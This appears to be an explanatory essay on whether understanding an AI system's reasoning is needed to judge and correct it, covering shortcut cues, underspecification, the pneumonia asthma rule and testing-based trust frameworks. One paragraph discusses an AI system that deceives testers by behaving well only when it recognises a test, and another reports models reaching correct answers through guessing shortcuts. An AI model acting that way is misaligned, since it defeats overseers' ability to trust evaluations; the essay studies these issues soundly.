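# Whether understanding an AI system's reasoning is needed to judge its reliability and to correct it

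## What the question asks

Many AI systems learn what to do from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from mail that people have marked as junk, and a language model learns from large amounts of text. Often nobody, including the developers, knows how such a system gets from an input to an output. People still have to decide how far to rely on it and correct it when it goes wrong. Researchers in machine learning, human-computer interaction and AI safety disagree about whether doing these things requires understanding the system's reasoning. One camp holds that without knowing how a system reaches its answers, people cannot tell when the answers will stop being good or aim a correction at the actual fault. The other holds that people can establish how good a system is by testing it enough, and can improve it just by pointing out its wrong outputs.

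The question contains two disputes, one about judging a system and one about correcting it. Judging a system means saying how often it will do its job, and on which inputs. Correcting it means giving feedback that makes its later outputs better, including on inputs that nobody has corrected yet. A person can know precisely how often a system fails without knowing what feedback would improve it, and can also improve it by marking its errors without ever learning its failure rate.

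The question took this form around 2010, in work on letting ordinary users fix systems that learn from them. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues pointed out in *Explanatory Debugging* (2010) that the specialist who writes a learning program cannot repair every user's copy, so only the user can judge the result. Yet the spam filters of the time let users mark a decision as wrong but not explain why.

### Two mail sorters with the same score

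A hypothetical program files messages from a sports mailing list under hockey or baseball, and it comes in two versions. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a real prototype that did this with newsgroup posts. The topic version uses the words in a message, counting "goalie" and "puck" towards hockey and "inning" and "pitcher" towards baseball. The sender version uses only the sender's name. In its training mail, Bob nearly always wrote about hockey and Carol about baseball, so it files Bob's messages under hockey and Carol's under baseball, whatever they wrote. Each version files 95% of 1,000 test messages correctly.

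A user can predict from that score that either version will file about 95% of next month's mail correctly, provided the mail comes from the same people and covers the same subjects in the same proportions. The margin of error is 1.4 percentage points because the test used only 1,000 messages. The user doesn't need to know which version is running to make this prediction.

The user cannot tell from the score which version the sorter is, and so cannot tell what will happen when the mail changes. Such a change is an example of what researchers call a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The sender's name is an example of what they call a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. The figures below are calculated for the two imaginary sorters, assuming that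 a version with no usable cue decides by coin toss.

| Change in the mail | Topic version | Sender version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Half the messages come from new writers | 95% | 72.5% |
| All the messages come from new writers | 95% | 50% |
| Every regular writer takes up the other sport | 95% | 5% |
| The regular writers switch to a language absent from the training mail | 50% | 95% |

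The sender version is worse at handling the changes that anyone running a mailing list should expect, but it is not worse in every respect, as the last row shows.

The user can easily find out which version is running without inspecting its internals, by putting Carol's name on one of Bob's hockey messages and seeing whether the folder changes. But the user must first suspect that the sender determines the folder, which is easy with two candidate cues and harder with the thousands in a real message.

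The example is hardly exaggerated. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for a widely used machine-learning library, describes a simple classifier trained on posts from four newsgroups, on atheism, computer graphics, space and religion. The classifier reaches an F-score of 0.88. (The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) Among its most heavily weighted words are "keith" and "livesey", the names of two people who posted often. When the developers strip headers, signatures and quoted passages from the test posts, the F-score falls to 0.77, and retraining on stripped posts does not restore it. Names do not account for all of the fall, since the headers also revealed, for example, whether the writer was at a university. A companion page, scikit-learn's *Classification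 of text documents using sparse features*, lists "caltech" among the five strongest cues for atheism, because it appears in e-mail addresses in the posts.

In the first example, the test posts were all later than the training posts. This was a sensible precaution, but it didn't expose the problem, presumably because many of the same people kept posting. Inspecting the weights raised the suspicion, and a new test then measured the problem.

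### What the terms mean

**Reliability** is how often a system meets a stated standard over a stated range of inputs. The claim "the sorter is 95% reliable" is incomplete unless it specifies which mail. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly ask for a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, which holds only while those conditions stay materially the same (*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*).

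Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability, even under the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat reliability as a property of behaviour measurable from outside, and split it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure how consistent outcomes are, they run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0. Both succeed half the time overall, but a user can learn which tasks to give only in the case of the first agent.

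For systems that generate text, Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. By that standard, the sender version fails even on the messages it files correctly. The standard can be defended, but it settles the question by definition, because if reliability includes sound reasoning, judging reliability requires examining the reasoning. The question stays open only if reliability is defined by outcomes.

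A **mental model** is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds. A functional model covers how to use the system, such as knowing that a message sorter will learn from a message being dragged to another folder. A structural model covers how the system works, such as which cues the sorter uses and how it combines them. Many people know how to use a computer but not what to do when it won't start. In this dispute, "understanding" nearly always means having a structural model, and the 2012 paper is notable for directly addressing whether users need a sound one.

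*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows the terms **soundness** and **completeness** from formal logic. Soundness is the extent to which a mental model or an explanation is true of the system, and completeness is how much of the system it covers. "The word 'goalie' counts towards hockey" is a perfectly sound but very incomplete description of the topic version. An explanation that replaced the sorter's actual arithmetic with one simple rule that usually gives the same result would be less sound.

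**Faithful and plausible explanations** are easy to confuse. A faithful explanation gives what actually drove the output, while a plausible one agrees with what people think should drive it, whether or not it did. Suppose the sender version files Bob's message under hockey and the screen highlights the word "goalie" as the reason. That explanation is plausible but false. "Because Bob sent it" is faithful, though most users would take it for a bug. Faithfulness is also narrower than soundness. If a sorter used both words and names, it could be true that "goalie" counts towards hockey even though the sender's name decided where this message went, so citing "goalie" would be sound but not faithful.

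Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case. Reading it more carefully will not help, because a person who could check it that way would already know how the model works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that readers instead rely on their existing beliefs about how the task should be done. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default, because the models are trained on human text to produce humanlike answers.

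Researchers have not settled on a way to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to treat it as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will misdescribe the model on some inputs. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

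An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it without learning anything true about its reasoning. So if explanations help people judge a system in an experiment, that does not by itself show that understanding helped them.

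A person with **black-box access** to an AI system can only give it inputs and see its outputs. **White-box access** also lets them read or change the model's internal values. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds grey-box access for levels in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind an answer, and outside-the-box access for background information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

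Access to a system is different from understanding it, though people on both sides confuse the two. Someone who holds every weight of a large language model may have no real structural mental model of it. By contrast, swapping a few names in messages to the sender version may soon give a person an excellent one, even if sending messages is the only access they have.

**Label feedback and explanation feedback** are two ways to correct a system. Label feedback gives only the right answer for an example, such as that a message belongs under baseball. Explanation feedback says which reasons or features the system should or should not use, such as that it should ignore the sender. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of Alice, an engineer who wants mail from her colleague Bob to go in her sports folder if it mentions hockey and in her project folder if it is about work. She can move one of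 Bob's hockey messages to the sports folder and hope that the program learns from the mention of hockey, but the label is equally consistent with a rule that puts all of Bob's mail there. More labels would distinguish the two rules, but Alice does not have enough mail from Bob, and the hockey season may be over by the time she does.

### Three strengths of "needed"

Alice is short of messages and time. With a few hundred more messages, she could fix her program using labels alone, without explanation feedback. "Needed" covers at least three claims: that judging or correcting a system is *impossible* without understanding it, that it is possible but *impractical*, and that understanding is merely *helpful*. The line between impossible and impractical depends on the deadline and how many examples are available.

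All three claims appear in papers that Todd Kulesza co-wrote. The 2013 paper opens with the strong version, that users need "some degree of understanding" of how a system works before they can correctly debug it. The 2015 paper claims that understanding makes correction more efficient. In its experiment, participants who could only label messages ended up with the better sorter once every word counted as a feature (an F-score of 0.94 against 0.87), though they had labelled almost four times as many messages. That result rules out a stronger claim for that task. *Power to the People*, a survey by Amershi, Cakmak, Kulesza and a fourth author, says that people with little or no expertise can steer a learning system by trial and error, and that showing them how it works helps in some cases. These statements are compatible if the first is read loosely. Showing that plain labels improved some system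 refutes the claim that correction is impossible without understanding, but not the other two.

Two 2024 papers on judging AI systems also disagree less than their wording suggests. Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient in their title, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls it "minimally necessary" and praises black-box audits because their results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. The second paper sets a minimum, that auditors must at least be able to query the actual system, whatever other access they get. The first is about how much more they could find with more access, and a good part of its case concerns efficiency and precision. White-box attacks, for instance, find failures with less effort, and tools for reading a model's internals allow more exact repairs.

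Casper and colleagues also make some stronger points. An AI system has far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors who can only query it (black-box access) have to guess which ones matter, and they miss unusual failures. They also cannot fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it has a dormant harmful ability. This rules out a technique, but it would take a further argument to show that auditors cannot reach a sound judgement without it. A technique that needs white-box access also need not involve understanding. An auditor can use a model's internal values to search automatically for an input that makes it fail, and find one without knowing why it fails.

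## The argument that understanding is needed

People who think understanding is needed believe that many real systems are like the sender version of the mail sorter, which scores well because it relies on a cue that will one day stop working. Their argument about judging a system has four steps.

1. Two systems with the same test score can rely on different cues.
2. When the inputs change, one of them can keep working while the other fails.
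3. The inputs a system receives in use will differ from its test inputs, and nobody can list all the differences beforehand.
4. So a test score leaves open how reliable the system will be in use, and to settle that, somebody has to find out which cues it relies on.

The argument about correcting a system adds three more.

5. When a system reaches the right answer through the wrong cue, it makes no error that anyone can see.
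6. Label feedback would only repeat the right answer, so it cannot fix the reasoning.
7. When the system does make an error, many different changes would produce the right answer. A user who does not know which cue caused the error cannot ask for the right change.

### How much each author claims

Few people hold every part of this argument in its strongest form. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, makes the broadest claim. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that developers "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out, because they do not understand the mechanisms inside their models. But he also says the matter is not all-or-nothing and that each advance in reading models' internals makes problems easier to diagnose, which is closer to saying that understanding is helpful than that it is needed.

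Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) focus mostly on correction in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. They argue that "proper interaction requires transparency" and an understanding of the model's logic, but they accept that a functional mental model is often enough for people to interact with a system.

Kulesza and colleagues wrote in 2015 that explanations seem to be "a necessary condition" for users to learn how a system works. This claim does not imply that users must understand a system to correct it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, focuses more on which systems people should use. In a 2019 article, Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is no substitute.

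### Equal scores, different cues

The best evidence that models with equal scores can rely on different cues comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which resembles the training data but was not used in training. The procedure picks one of these models more or less arbitrarily.

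D'Amour and colleagues show with an epidemic model that this can happen even when the form of the model is exactly right. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the case counts show a growth rate of 0.2 per day. A β of 0.4 with a *D* of 5 fits, and so does a β of 0.25 with a *D* of 20, so the early counts can't distinguish them. But under the model's equations, the first pair has about 15% of the population infected at the peak, and the second about 48%. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found two settings whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

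They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training). On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images. The spread between copies depended on how the images were altered, and when the researchers brightened them instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

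The copies can also differ in which shortcuts they use. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how strongly they associated professions with a gender. The correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Underspecification is a different problem from a shortcut that improves the score. If doctors draw ink marks around the skin lesions that worry them, any classifier trained on the photographs will do better by using the ink, so every copy should have the same fault. With underspecification, one copy may have a fault that the next does not. This is as much a problem for people who rely on understanding as for people who rely on testing, because what either group learns about one copy may not be true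 of its replacement.

In another well-known case, a classifier relied on a cue that nobody had thought of. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared an older type of image classifier with a neural network on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two had almost the same average precision for horses (a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one), at 80.45% and 81.60%. The researchers then used attribution to score how much each pixel contributed to the answer. For the neural network, the high scores fell on the horse and rider. For the older classifier, they often fell on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The older classifier no longer found a horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse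 picture, and it found one in a picture of a sports car when they pasted the tag onto it.

The name comes from Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to the questioner's posture.

Retellings sometimes exaggerate the case. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a classifier that could identify horses almost perfectly because of the tags. But four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier also used horses with riders and the hurdles at riding events. The older classifier scored lower overall, averaging 60% across all 20 kinds of object compared with the neural network's 72%, so anyone choosing by the overall score would have picked the better system without knowing about the tags.

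### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

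Another method produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home as low-risk would deny them the care that had lowered their risk.

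I think this is the best example for the argument, because a larger test of the usual kind would not have exposed the fault. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so the rule held for them too. The researchers also could not ethically have withheld care from asthmatic patients to see what would happen.

The evidence about the neural network itself is weaker, because nobody showed that it had learned the asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues write that it "certainly" had, but Caruana (2017), in slides for a talk, says only "probably". The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they did not know what else might need repair. Pregnant patients, for example, might also have received extra care. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about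 asthma but let them simply change the weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets. It uses a separate curve for each feature and a chart for each of a few pairs of features, then adds up the results. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The model had learned the asthma pattern, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which no one on the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but did not confirm this.

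Whether the asthma rule is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who can assume patients will get the usual care. It needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide on that care. To judge the model, somebody therefore has to know how the data arose and what the predictions are for, as well as read the rule.

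### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The same problem occurs in much newer systems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions by eleven language models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for correct answers that a model had reached by guessing, or by trying candidates until one fitted, when the problem called for a derivation. These made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of a model's correct answers, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the problems right and Kimi-K3 got 46.9%, but excluding these answers lowers their scores to 38.0% and 41.7%, which puts Kimi-K3 ahead.

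These figures are rough. Other language models classified the solutions, and their labels matched those of human experts for only 75.4% of a sample. They missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But more than a third of the solutions in that sample used shortcuts. If a model used shortcuts in less than about 30% of its solutions, the same error rates would produce more false alarms than misses, and the reported rate would be too high.

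Whether a shortcut matters can depend on what the result is used for. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby, and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right. Someone who only wants the primes can rely on the answer, but the shortcut matters to someone who takes the score as evidence that the model can derive results, including results it can't check.

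When Ren and colleagues told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and to give up if they had no rigorous solution, the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

A right answer gives label feedback very little to work with, and confirming it can even strengthen the wrong cue. The mail sorter that Kulesza and colleagues built shows how. It estimates how typical a word is of a folder as

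(1 + times the word appears in the folder) ÷ (number of different words in all folders + total words in the folder).

Suppose the sender's name counts as a word, and a user confirms that one of Bob's messages about hockey belongs under hockey. The sorter adds every word in the message to the folder's counts, including "Bob" as well as "goalie", so it now associates Bob with hockey more strongly.

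A message from Bob about baseball would have the opposite effect, since its label would conflict with the name. The claim that labels cannot fix the reasoning is therefore too strong in general, but about right for someone like Alice, who has only a few messages from Bob.

Scores on ordinary tests may also give developers no reason to remove a wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records relied partly on the time of day and on which blood tests staff had ordered. These can reflect a hospital's routine more than a patient's health. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamps scored just as well, so comparing scores would not have shown developers that the time stamps were a problem.

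However, knowing which cue a model relies on doesn't guarantee that researchers can fix the model. According to *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), detecting shortcuts with attribution is well established, but getting models to stop relying on them is still an open challenge.

*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses an objection to aiming corrections at reasons. The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that an explanation helps only people who already know which reasons are acceptable, and that those people could write the reasons down as rules and do without machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to state all the good ones, just as they can tell whether someone drives well without being able to describe driving in full. The asthma case supports Buijsman. The rule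 was obviously wrong to anyone who read it, but that didn't mean anyone could have written a complete set of rules for predicting deaths from pneumonia.

### Would the right test have been enough?

The main objection to the argument is that all these faults show up in behaviour once somebody runs the right test. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by showing that the horse failed when the people questioning it did not know the answers. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed their suspicion about the copyright tag by cutting and pasting it. D'Amour and colleagues found the differences between their models by giving them specially designed inputs, and they mainly recommend more tests of this kind. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) even defines shortcut reasoning by whether the model's answer passes with a hint and fails without it.

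Defenders of the argument reply that people have to suspect a cue before they can test for it. Past cases largely support them. Nobody seems to have noticed the copyright tags until attribution highlighted the corner of the picture, and Caruana says people discovered the asthma rule because they could read it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that audits using explanations have repeatedly found faults that weren't obvious in otherwise accurate models. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that designing tests with good coverage is a major challenge and takes knowledge of the field.

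But the reply is not true of every test, because sometimes it is enough to know what *should* matter. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays, and some classifiers detected COVID-19 as well as before. The researchers did not need to guess which cue those classifiers were using, because a system that doesn't need to see the lungs can't be diagnosing a lung disease properly. However, such a test only shows that something is wrong and doesn't identify the cue, which a person would need to know to target a correction.

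A computer can also test many cues without anyone having to suspect a particular one first. The pneumonia data had only 46 features per patient. A program could have changed each one in turn, recorded whether the neural network's predicted risk went up or down, and given the list to a doctor. If the network had learned the asthma rule, the doctor would probably have noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. This test needs only black-box access. But the doctor would still be judging the network by its reasons, so the example is a stronger argument against the need to look inside a system than against the need to understand its reasoning. The test also becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows. The 46 features already make 1,035 pairs, and a photograph or a page of text has no such short list of features to change.

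Looking at explanations doesn't guarantee finding the cue either. The neural network that had correctly focused on horses used a shortcut for aeroplanes. It relied on the padding that the researchers had added at the edges of the pictures to make them square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the attributions by hand, and found it only when a program sorted them into groups. A language model's written reasoning can also omit the cue. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives the example of adding to a question that a famous professor favours option C. Models tend to follow the suggestion and then justify the answer on other grounds.

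Amodei raises a harder case for testing: a system that deceives its testers. Such a system might behave well whenever it recognises a test, which would make good behaviour in tests poor evidence of good behaviour in use. Amodei compares testing it to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. The testers may know exactly what they're worried about and still be unable to test for it, unless they can make the test indistinguishable from real use. This is the strongest reason in principle for wanting to look inside a system. In 2025, though, Amodei acknowledged that nobody had solid evidence of such deception in truly real-world conditions, only in experiments designed to produce it.

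## The argument that tested behaviour is enough to judge reliability

People on the other side of the dispute argue that reliability is a fact about what a system does, so the best evidence for it is the system's behaviour, and studying its reasoning is the wrong place to start. On this view, anyone who wants to rely on a system should say exactly what they need it to do and then test whether it does it, but they don't need to know how.

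Shen (2022) gives the most formal version of this argument in *Trust in AI*. Shen claims in the subtitle that interpretability (understanding a system's inner workings) is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while "black-box interaction" is both. The philosopher Maya Krishnan defended a related view in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often achieve them without it.

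Shen treats an AI system as a tool that always gives the same output for the same input, if the input includes the random seed. On this view, the tool has no motives, so trusting it is only a matter of predicting its outputs. Amodei worries about systems that deceive their testers, but if Shen's assumption holds, such a system can behave differently in use only when its input differs from the test's. However, the real input might be months of correspondence or a working company network, which is hard to reproduce in a test.

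### Trust contracts

Just as a reliability figure needs a stated range of inputs, trust in a system needs a statement of what people trust it to do. Shen calls this statement a trust contract, and it has three parts:

- a range of inputs, or formally a probability distribution over them
- one or more tasks, each of which runs the system on some inputs and computes a score, such as an error rate or a measure of fairness
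- a success test *S*, which turns the scores into 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The evidence consists of what Shen calls behaviour certificates. Each one pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about how the system will behave. If *B* stands for all the certificates a person has, the system's trustworthiness for that person is

P(*S* = 1 | *B*),

the probability that it will fulfil the contract, given the evidence. Shen calls this probability subjective, and people who have seen different evidence can reasonably disagree about it.

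A certificate can be a test score or a mathematical proof that a network of a certain design ignores the order of its inputs. A rotated photograph that a classifier gets wrong can also be a certificate, because it is evidence that the classifier will get other rotated photographs wrong. Interpretability can supply certificates too. Researchers found that an image classifier was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, which suggests that it will miss sauce with no spoon nearby. But in this framework, knowing how a system works matters only if it leads to a prediction about what the system will do.

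A certificate can also cover more than the tests support. Shen says that people working on early medical systems often saw good results on one hospital's patients and concluded that the system would work at another hospital. The evidence was sound, but it only supported a conclusion about the first hospital.

Suppose the user of the mail sorter writes a contract for more mail of the kind in the test, under which the sorter succeeds if it files at least 90% of messages correctly. A sorter that was only 90% reliable would score 95% or more on the test less than once in a million tries, so the user can be practically certain of success.

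### How much access a judge needs

Shen then asks how much access to a system a person needs to judge it, and ranks four levels of access.

| Level | Access | Questions a person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the system exists | None |
| 1 | Knows about it but has limited ability to run it | What kinds of things go in and come out? |
| 2 | Can run it at will | How well does it do on any task and any data? |
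| 3 | Can run it at will and see how it works | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

The argument that level 2 is sufficient starts from the claim that we can judge whether a system will fulfil a contract if we can run it on any task and any data, which is what level 2 allows. Level 3 adds only a view of the inside, so the argument concludes that nobody needs that view.

Suppose the mail sorter's user expects half of next season's messages to come from new writers, and still wants 90% filed correctly. The topic version would meet that target, filing 95% correctly, but the sender version would file only 72.5% correctly. If the user thinks the two versions equally likely, the old test score leaves the probability of success at 50%, because both versions scored the same. But the user can run the sorter on 20 messages by strangers from another sports list. If it files 19 correctly,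 the odds are about 20,000 to 1 that it will meet the target.

The user only needed to know that new people would be writing, not to suspect that the sorter was using names. This is the best reply to the previous section's claim that people must suspect a cue before they can test for it. A tester can instead ask how the inputs will change, which requires knowing about the mailing list rather than the sorter.

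However, the argument for level 2 assumes that testers can run the system on any input and compare its answer with the right one. In the pneumonia case, the hospital records could not supply the right answer for asthmatic patients sent home.

In Shen's framework, people can estimate a system's performance directly when they have plenty of examples from the contract's range of inputs. Otherwise, they have to infer it from other evidence. Shen recommends estimating wherever possible, but with the pneumonia models people had to infer performance, and the asthma rule was useful evidence.

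The ladder also treats understanding as coming with access to the inside of a system, but the user can gain understanding at level 2 by swapping names on the sorter's messages. So Shen's argument shows at most that nobody needs to look inside a system. The stronger conclusion, that nobody needs to understand it, holds when testers can get enough examples with right answers, as with the 20 messages from strangers.

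### Whether running the system is necessary

Shen claims in the subtitle that black-box interaction is *necessary*, but the text limits the claim to "many real problems", since a person can judge a very simple system just by reading it. Interaction is needed for these problems because reading becomes less dependable as systems grow. Programmers test large programs even after checking the code, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users that some of his code might have bugs because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Likewise, drugs must be tested in trials before they are accepted, even when the theory behind them is convincing.

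Shen adds that, according to results in mathematical logic, some programs' behaviour can't be worked out without running them. This is weaker support than it seems, because running such a program may not show how it will behave either. A program that has been running for a week might stop tomorrow, or it might never stop.

Not everyone who relies on a system has to run it. A patient with a pacemaker, for example, depends on tests that other people carried out. Shen's argument supports the claim that *somebody* must have tried the system before anyone relies on it for something complicated.

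### What Shen concedes

Shen accepts that interpretability has three advantages. The first is that it can reduce the amount of data needed. Someone who knows that the sender version uses only names can predict that it will fail on new writers without collecting any of their messages.

Examining a system's reasoning is especially good at revealing faults. Wrong reasoning is strong evidence that a system will fail on inputs where the difference matters, but even dozens of signs that it has learned the right things do not establish that it will perform well. The opposing camp's famous successes, the asthma rule and the copyright tag, both gave reasons to distrust a system, but neither discovery would have shown how often the repaired system would be right.

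Finally, interpretability helps when the contract is vague. A person might see that a model is unfair before they can say which definition of fairness it violates. Shen would prefer people to define the contract first, then build a system to meet it.

This last concession matters more than Shen suggests. The argument for understanding depends on the premise that nobody can list in advance all the ways the inputs will change. If that is true, the contract for almost any system used for a long time is partly vague. The two camps therefore disagree less about what testing can do than about how well people can predict the inputs a system will receive. Those inputs are fairly predictable for a mailing list, but not for a general-purpose assistant that millions of people use for whatever they like.

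Shen argues that interpretability has some drawbacks. An explanation can be wrong, so people who rely on one must also decide whether to trust it. And a readable model is less trustworthy than an opaque one if it fails more often at what it is trusted to do.

### Drugs and instruments

Defenders of testing often point out that doctors already read electrocardiograms without knowing how the machine produces them. According to Shen, patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually stop as the device keeps working. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma make the same point about MRI scanners, which physicians use and take responsibility for without being able to explain fully.

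The comparison with instruments is weaker than it looks, because there may be no one who understands a large neural network as well as engineers understand the scanners they design. Even if a doctor doesn't know how a scanner works, its engineers can work out in advance what would distort the picture.

Drugs are a closer match for AI systems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They could rely on it because it had worked for so many people, and because new patients would have much the same bodies as earlier ones. The second condition often fails for AI systems, because their inputs can change much faster than human bodies do.

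### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, fits the practice of judging a system by its tested behaviour. Under this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. For example, people who see that a door is closed are justified in believing that it is, though few of them could describe how vision works.

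*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) retells a standard example in which an expert and a novice bird-watcher both correctly name the same bird. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, although the expert could not say exactly how they recognised the bird. The paper also describes how a reliable process can break down. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, but pools of crude oil polarise light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in them and get stuck.

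In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They call the program reliable if it produces trustworthy results most of the time, and argue that hospital staff are then justified in believing that a dose it calculates is right.

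Goldman's theory requires only that the process *be* reliable. Computational reliabilism also requires people to have reasons for thinking so, as Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out. Durán and Formanek listed four sources of such reasons, which they called reliability indicators:

- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
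- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of a model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) instead sorts the indicators into three types: the system's technical performance, the scientific concepts and methods built into it, and whether scientists and the public accept it after debate and further testing.

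Durán and Jongsma prefer these indicators to transparency because they think transparency leads to a regress. To explain an opaque algorithm, researchers often use a second program that shows which variables mattered. But the second program might also be opaque, and might leave out something important, so they would need a third to check it. Durán and Pozzi (2025) argue in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that the regress ends only if researchers reach a program that people can check for themselves, or trust one without checking it.

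This objection applies to only some explanations. Caruana's readable models need no second program to explain them. Lapuschkin and colleagues used one to find the copyright tag, but then checked its result by testing the classifier. Tests raise the same problem, since somebody has to vouch for the test data and for the people who labelled it. With both explanations and tests, people stop checking when they have enough independent evidence.

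### Whether the indicators bring understanding back in

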